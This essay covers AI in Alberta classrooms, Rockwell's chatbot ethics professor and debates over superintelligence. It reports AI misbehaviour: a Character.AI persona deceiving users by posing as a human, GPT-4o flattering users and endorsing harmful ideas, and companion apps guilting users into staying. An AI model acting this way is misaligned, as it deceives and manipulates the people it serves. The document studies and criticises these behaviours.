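The ATA surveyed 2,148 teachers and school leaders in December 2023, according to ATA News' *Alberta teachers have mixed views on AI*, though the association later gave the date as November. Half had tried AI in the previous six months. About 29% expected it to have a positive effect on education and 37% a negative one, and six in ten did not think their schools were prepared. Philip McRae, who had been on the scoping team, reported a "dire need for explicit policy guidance". He said teachers' fears included "moral passivity", or leaving moral decisions to machines,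 and "cognitive atrophy", the loss of mental skills through disuse. The scoping team had discussed both ideas in 2021.

The Alberta Teachers' Association's *Literacy and Numeracy Screeners, Classroom Conditions, Cellphone Bans and AI* (2025) reports that the share who had used AI in the past six months had risen to 78% by January 2025. The sample was 2,833, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey was voluntary and the question covered personal as well as professional use. A better measure of AI in teaching is the 68% who used it for work such as planning lessons, supporting writing and giving feedback. One teacher wrote, "There are not any rules guiding the use of AI." Another had become less willing to accept work that students did out of sight.

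### Which questions have answers

The question about teaching AI writing tools has come closest to an answer. Amii began a pilot with 58 high school teachers in May 2023 and produced four learning kits, according to its *AI in the Classroom* (2023). One kit was about using ChatGPT responsibly and another was about the effects of AI on society. The kits included lesson plans, slides and assessments.

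In April 2026 the province agreed to give Amii more than $2.7 million over three years to develop school kits and teacher resources, according to the Government of Alberta's *Helping students harness the power of AI*. Amii (2026) expects the new kits to reach school boards by spring 2028, almost seven years after the scoping team asked its question. It also reports 5,000 teachers trained so far and more than 1,500 actively using its resources, but these figures don't show what students learned. The Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* has since promised Amii a further role and sets out $50 million over five years, including $5 million from the education ministry.

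Most of the team's other questions were about choosing and controlling software, and kits that teach students about AI do not answer them. A school board still needs to know how to judge a contract, who should test a product before students use it, and who hears an appeal against an automated grade. The April agreement created no provincial procedure for approving AI products or for appeals. The education minister promised "clear expectations around privacy, security and academic integrity", which may lead to firmer rules, and individual boards may have their own.

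It is also unclear how much say teachers will have. The government and Amii planned to consult "businesses and education partners" in the fall of 2026. The ATA could be one of those partners, but the announcement quoted only two ministers, Amii's chief executive and the head of one school, with no comment from a classroom teacher or ATA representative.

Neither the province nor Amii mentioned the scoping project when they announced the kits, and Rockwell's chair at Amii isn't evidence that he influenced the kits. The closest link is Adams, who later wrote a case study with Sean Groten and Jillian Kowalchuk. Kowalchuk appears to be the Amii adviser behind the 2023 kits. Their study, *AI, Reconciliation, and Settler Teachers' Mediated Morality*, describes a teacher who uses ChatGPT to generate Cree star stories for a science unit, hoping to bring Indigenous knowledge into class. The kits would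 benefit from a case like this, because a fluent story may misrepresent the people it is meant to honour, and a teacher from outside the community may not notice.

Sabbaghan (2026), in *Should AI Chatbots Simulate Care for Students?*, reported that Alberta's teachers oppose chatbots that simulate care for students, but added that their opposition need not mean a total ban. Two months later, Hobson (2026), in *'Wild West'*, reported that teachers and technology experts in Canada were still asking for a consistent framework for AI in classrooms.

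## A chatbot as ethics professor, and his view of superintelligence

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Rockwell made a chatbot that plays an ethics professor. He used Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to fictional characters. He invited readers of The Conversation to question the chatbot and record the dialogue, but told them not to trust everything it said, since the site warns that its characters make everything up. He had also tried and failed to get it to admit that it is unethical for a chatbot to fool people by pretending to be human.

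Rockwell has asked his students to generate dialogues with different chatbots. According to the University of Alberta, they had to write a series of questions that would lead to a fruitful conversation about ethics, and to think about what a dialogue is for, how to script a good one and how to judge the result. Rockwell thought this gave them a reason to reread ancient dialogues and see how those work as drama. He suggested that people worried about plagiarism teach students to get ideas and alternative approaches from a chatbot and then edit the results into a coherent whole.

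He did not name the course, but information ethics seems the most likely one. The University of Alberta's *Geoffrey Rockwell, PhD* lists it among the subjects he teaches, along with text analysis and the theory of humanities computing. In fall 2026 he was teaching a survey of digital humanities and was scheduled to teach an interdisciplinary topics course in January.

The professor's refusal to admit it is a chatbot reveals little about ethics, because a Character.AI character is a language model playing a role, and a model playing a human professor will tend to insist that it is one. A confession would also have been weak evidence. The Prindle Institute, writing about Anthropic's model Claude, distinguishes modelling moral judgement in an answer from exercising it before answering. A chatbot that apologises for deceiving someone may only be producing words that suit its role. But the refusal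 is a good classroom example. Students can watch a chatbot that talks fluently about ethics deceive them, then work out whether to blame the company that runs the service or the philosopher who created the character.

### What a speech can't do

Rockwell wrote his doctoral thesis on philosophical dialogue. He told Amii in 2023 that dialogue can bring together different positions on a subject "without resolving them". In his article, he said that works such as David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) let an author handle a delicate subject without taking a clear position. A student writing an essay on whether a hospital should let an algorithm allocate its beds will usually feel obliged to pick a side, but in a dialogue she can give a doctor and a patient's daughter the best arguments she can find and leave them disagreeing.

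His other reason comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which the schools team had used for its story about writing. Plato compares speeches with conversation, and Rockwell reads him as arguing that conversation is better. Rockwell thought that chatbots might adapt to the person using them, which a speech or an essay cannot do.

He is right that chatbots can adapt, but that doesn't make them good teachers. In the same dialogue, Socrates says that a skilled orator must learn the different kinds of soul and fit a speech to each, so adapting to listeners helps to persuade them as well as teach them. Socrates teaches well partly because he adapts his questions to the other person and still objects to what they say, whereas a chatbot can easily adapt without objecting.

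### Agreement and the ELIZA effect

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and praised even harmful or delusional ideas. According to Furze (2026) in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If developers train a model on users' immediate reactions, and users like being agreed with, the model will learn to agree with them.

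In *Is anyone paying attention?*, Coyne copied messages between ChatGPT and Claude and found that they agreed on everything. This was only one conversation, and he had given both the same warning about AI systems talking to each other, which probably encouraged agreement. Still, a chatbot that concedes every point can't supply the opposed positions that Rockwell values in a dialogue. A teacher can reduce the problem by having students tell the chatbot to defend a particular view and give it up only for a stated reason. Students can then judge whether it gave in too easily, which fits Rockwell's exercise well.

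A harder problem is the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to read a mind into a program that converses. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, one of its rules changed "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah". If someone typed "I am unhappy", ELIZA would ask how long they had been unhappy, although it did not understand the word. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

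The writer Douglas Hofstadter defined the Eliza effect as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into a computer's words (Dillon, 2019, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*). Rockwell gave a public lecture on it in March 2023, "The Eliza Effect: Data Ethics for Machine Learning". He told Amii that people "have evolved to attribute intelligence where it isn't necessarily there". His article also discussed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked with the company's LaMDA model and came to think it might be sentient. Google put Lemoine on leave when he went public.

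Calling a chatbot a professor probably makes the effect stronger, because the title suggests a person who knows things. But writing the questions and judging the transcript could help students notice how much of the meaning they supply themselves. Rockwell does not report in his article which influence was stronger. A teacher could get some idea by asking students before and after the exercise what they think the chatbot understands.

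### Persuasion, and the lawsuits over Character.AI

Alona Fyshe, the computing scientist who interviewed Rockwell for Amii, worried that ChatGPT could convince people of things that aren't true, and Rockwell agreed. He mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried to target advertisements at individuals, and said that people could now be "micro-targeting dialogue". Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections, and it can do this with millions of people at once. This relies on the same adaptability that Rockwell wanted for teaching.

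Furze describes a 2025 study in which Harvard Business School researchers examined 1,200 farewell messages on six AI companion apps. They found emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, in 37.4% of the chatbots' replies. The figure for Character.AI was 26.5%. These tactics increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times, though mostly because users were curious or angry. The researchers measured whether people stayed, which is only indirect evidence about whether a chatbot can change their beliefs. One app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the problem seems to come from how companies build their chatbots rather than from conversation with a machine.

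Character.AI, the service Rockwell used for his professor, later faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had formed an intense romantic attachment to one of its characters. Another family sued in September 2025 after the death of a 13-year-old. Late that year Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Furze thinks the lawsuits have established precedents, but a settlement does not decide whether the company was legally responsible.

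Garcia's son had used the service privately for months, so his death is poor evidence that an assigned exercise with a chatbot ethics professor would harm a university student. His death is still a good reason to use another service today. Some first-year students are 17, and the ban would also exclude them.

### Tutors that ask questions

Other philosophers have tried similar exercises, some with more detailed rules than Rockwell described. Mark Collier of the University of Minnesota built a tutor for his course on ethics and AI as part of a 2024–25 fellowship. He gave it the course readings and told it to ask probing questions without answering them. Walker's *Using AI tutor in philosophy class leads to deeply human conversation* describes how students picked a topic from the week's reading and discussed it with the tutor between Wednesday's class and Friday's. They posted the conversation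 with a note on whether their views had changed, and the class discussed the topics on Friday.

Two students said the tutor helped them think. One said it explained the material and offered counterarguments, which suggests it did not always stick to asking questions. Walker reports no comparison with a class that lacked the tutor, and Friday's discussion may account for much of the benefit. Collier thought that talking to the bot made students want to talk to each other more.

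Beale (2025), in *Dialogic Pedagogy for Large Language Models*, reviewed research on this kind of teaching and found that language models tend to give direct answers when a student would learn more by working them out. A teacher can instruct a model to reply with questions instead, but it may do so when the student needs an answer, or the reverse. It also has no information about what she already understands unless she reveals it. Students may, however, find a machine less intimidating than a teacher who questions them in front of the class. In one study Beale describes, 200 computer science students used four chatbots with different roles for a month, and the results suggested higher engagement and motivation, which are not the same as learning more. The review also covers chatbot research from before ChatGPT. Those studies often found positive effects on learning, but few measured it rigorously.

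Smithson and Zweber make the most developed case for grading such conversations in *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*. They teach philosophy at the University of North Carolina, Wilmington, and think that dialogues with a chatbot teach introductory students better than papers do. Like Rockwell, they appeal to the *Phaedrus*. A teacher can't question a paper to find out whether the student understands an argument, but a dialogue shows more of the student's reasoning.

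In 2023 they graded more than 500 dialogues and suspected cheating in two. They also graded more than 300 papers and successfully prosecuted dozens of students for misconduct. Part of the difference could be that cheating is harder to spot in a dialogue. They required a link to the original chat, so a cheat would have had to copy messages back and forth between two chats. As of late 2026, an AI agent can do that copying, so the link now offers much less protection.

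Better models also undermine one of Smithson and Zweber's most appealing examples. When students debated Descartes with ChatGPT, it caricatured his idea of "clear and distinct perception", and Smithson and Zweber could tell which students understood Descartes by who corrected it. A current model would probably get Descartes right. The teacher could tell it to make a mistake on purpose, but then the students would be looking for a planted error.

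One reader asked them why students shouldn't just talk to a classmate. They replied that they had tried it, but the conversations tended to "go off the rails" without a teacher's guidance. Oral exams take too much time when a teacher has several classes of 30 or more. These are good practical reasons for using a chatbot, but they don't show that a chatbot is a better partner than a person. Collier's arrangement, with the machine first and the class afterwards, seems the most sensible of the three.

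### What Rockwell said about superintelligence

In the same 2023 interview, Rockwell made three claims about large language models. Each could be true even if the others are false.

He disagreed with people who saw language models as a sign that artificial general intelligence, and with it superintelligence, was "very close". Three years later nobody has built a superintelligence, so he was right if "very close" meant a year or two. His view of where language models were leading is still open to dispute.

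Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. This is one expert's forecast and may well be wrong, but Irving has also worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so ignorance of how the models work doesn't explain his view.

Rockwell also said that aligning superintelligence, or making such a system pursue the aims people intend, is not the ethical problem "we're dealing with right now." He was more concerned about biased models and about uses of AI that people can't see, as with the refused mortgage. That priority doesn't follow from the belief that superintelligence is far away, because if it were fifteen years off and alignment needed fifteen years of research, the research would have to start today.

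Irving thinks governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now, and ideally would have done so already. That advice depends partly on the forecast of two to three years. But even someone who gave the forecast a one-in-five chance would have reason to want alignment research under way, because the research may take longer than the time left after any warning.

Alignment has also turned out to matter for ordinary products. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be supportive, but its training made it flatter users, which is a failure of alignment in a chatbot people were already using. Rockwell could accept this without contradicting himself, because he spoke only about superintelligence, but alignment is harder to separate from present harms than it seemed in 2023.

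He also claimed that a language model predicts which words should come next and does not understand them "the way you understand it". This is fairly safe as a comparison with people, since a model has never been refused a mortgage or sat an exam and probably doesn't understand those things as a person does. But prediction doesn't rule out every kind of understanding. A program that predicts the next move in written records of chess games will do better if it keeps track of where the pieces are, and it then represents something about the game as well as the notation.

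The claim is a useful warning against the ELIZA effect but a poor guide to what models can do. Smithson had a low opinion of language models as philosophers, yet said students could have a sensible discussion of utilitarianism with one for three or four pages. Students who learn only that a chatbot "just predicts words" may underestimate it.

### Present harms and the federal research council

Rockwell could reply that none of this removes the present harms. A person wrongly stopped at the border this year has been wronged whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or never. Vaast and Sieber (2026) begin *AI raises deep moral questions* with decisions about whether a traveller is flagged at the border, whether a mortgage is approved and whose neighbourhood a weapon system targets. They object that AI and the companies developing it now make such moral choices without the public or the government.

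This reply is correct that present harms deserve attention, but it doesn't settle how much money or research time they should get compared with the risks from more capable systems. That depends on how likely and how bad the later harms are, and on whether work done now would prevent them.

Rockwell now helps make decisions of roughly this kind. In February 2025 he joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which CIFAR runs. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven people, including the two co-directors, and Rockwell is the only one listed with a post in philosophy. The council advises CIFAR on research into the risks of advanced AI and ways to detect and reduce them. *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024) says the council was to meet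 monthly to set priorities and make funding decisions. Rockwell therefore has a say in which safety research gets public money, a role he did not have at AI4Society.

CIFAR announced the programme's first Catalyst Grants in June 2025. That November it launched research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. Courts and users could face both problems with existing models. CIFAR also publicised a call for applications to a global initiative on alignment research. None of this shows how Rockwell voted, and his seat on the council is not evidence that he has changed his mind about superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant can still want research on the risks of advanced AI systems, which include today's models.

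His public statements since 2023 don't settle the matter either. In early 2024 he told the University of Alberta that "nobody was paying a lot of attention to AI" until developers optimised a language model for dialogue. He exaggerated, since Canada had adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, but he was right that conversation brought AI to a much wider public. CIFAR says his book in progress covers the conversations people have about AI and those they can have with chatbots.

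In 2026 he prepared a keynote for DADH, a digital humanities conference scheduled for 31 October and 1 November in Taiwan. In the abstract, he mentions concerns about the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, "given the number of recent hacking events". He also raises the effects of handing research and writing tasks to AI, which is close to what he had encouraged students to try in his article for The Conversation. He still sees significant opportunities in AI for the digital humanities and urges humanists to bring their "practices of care and repair" to the problems. He does not mention superintelligence in the abstract.
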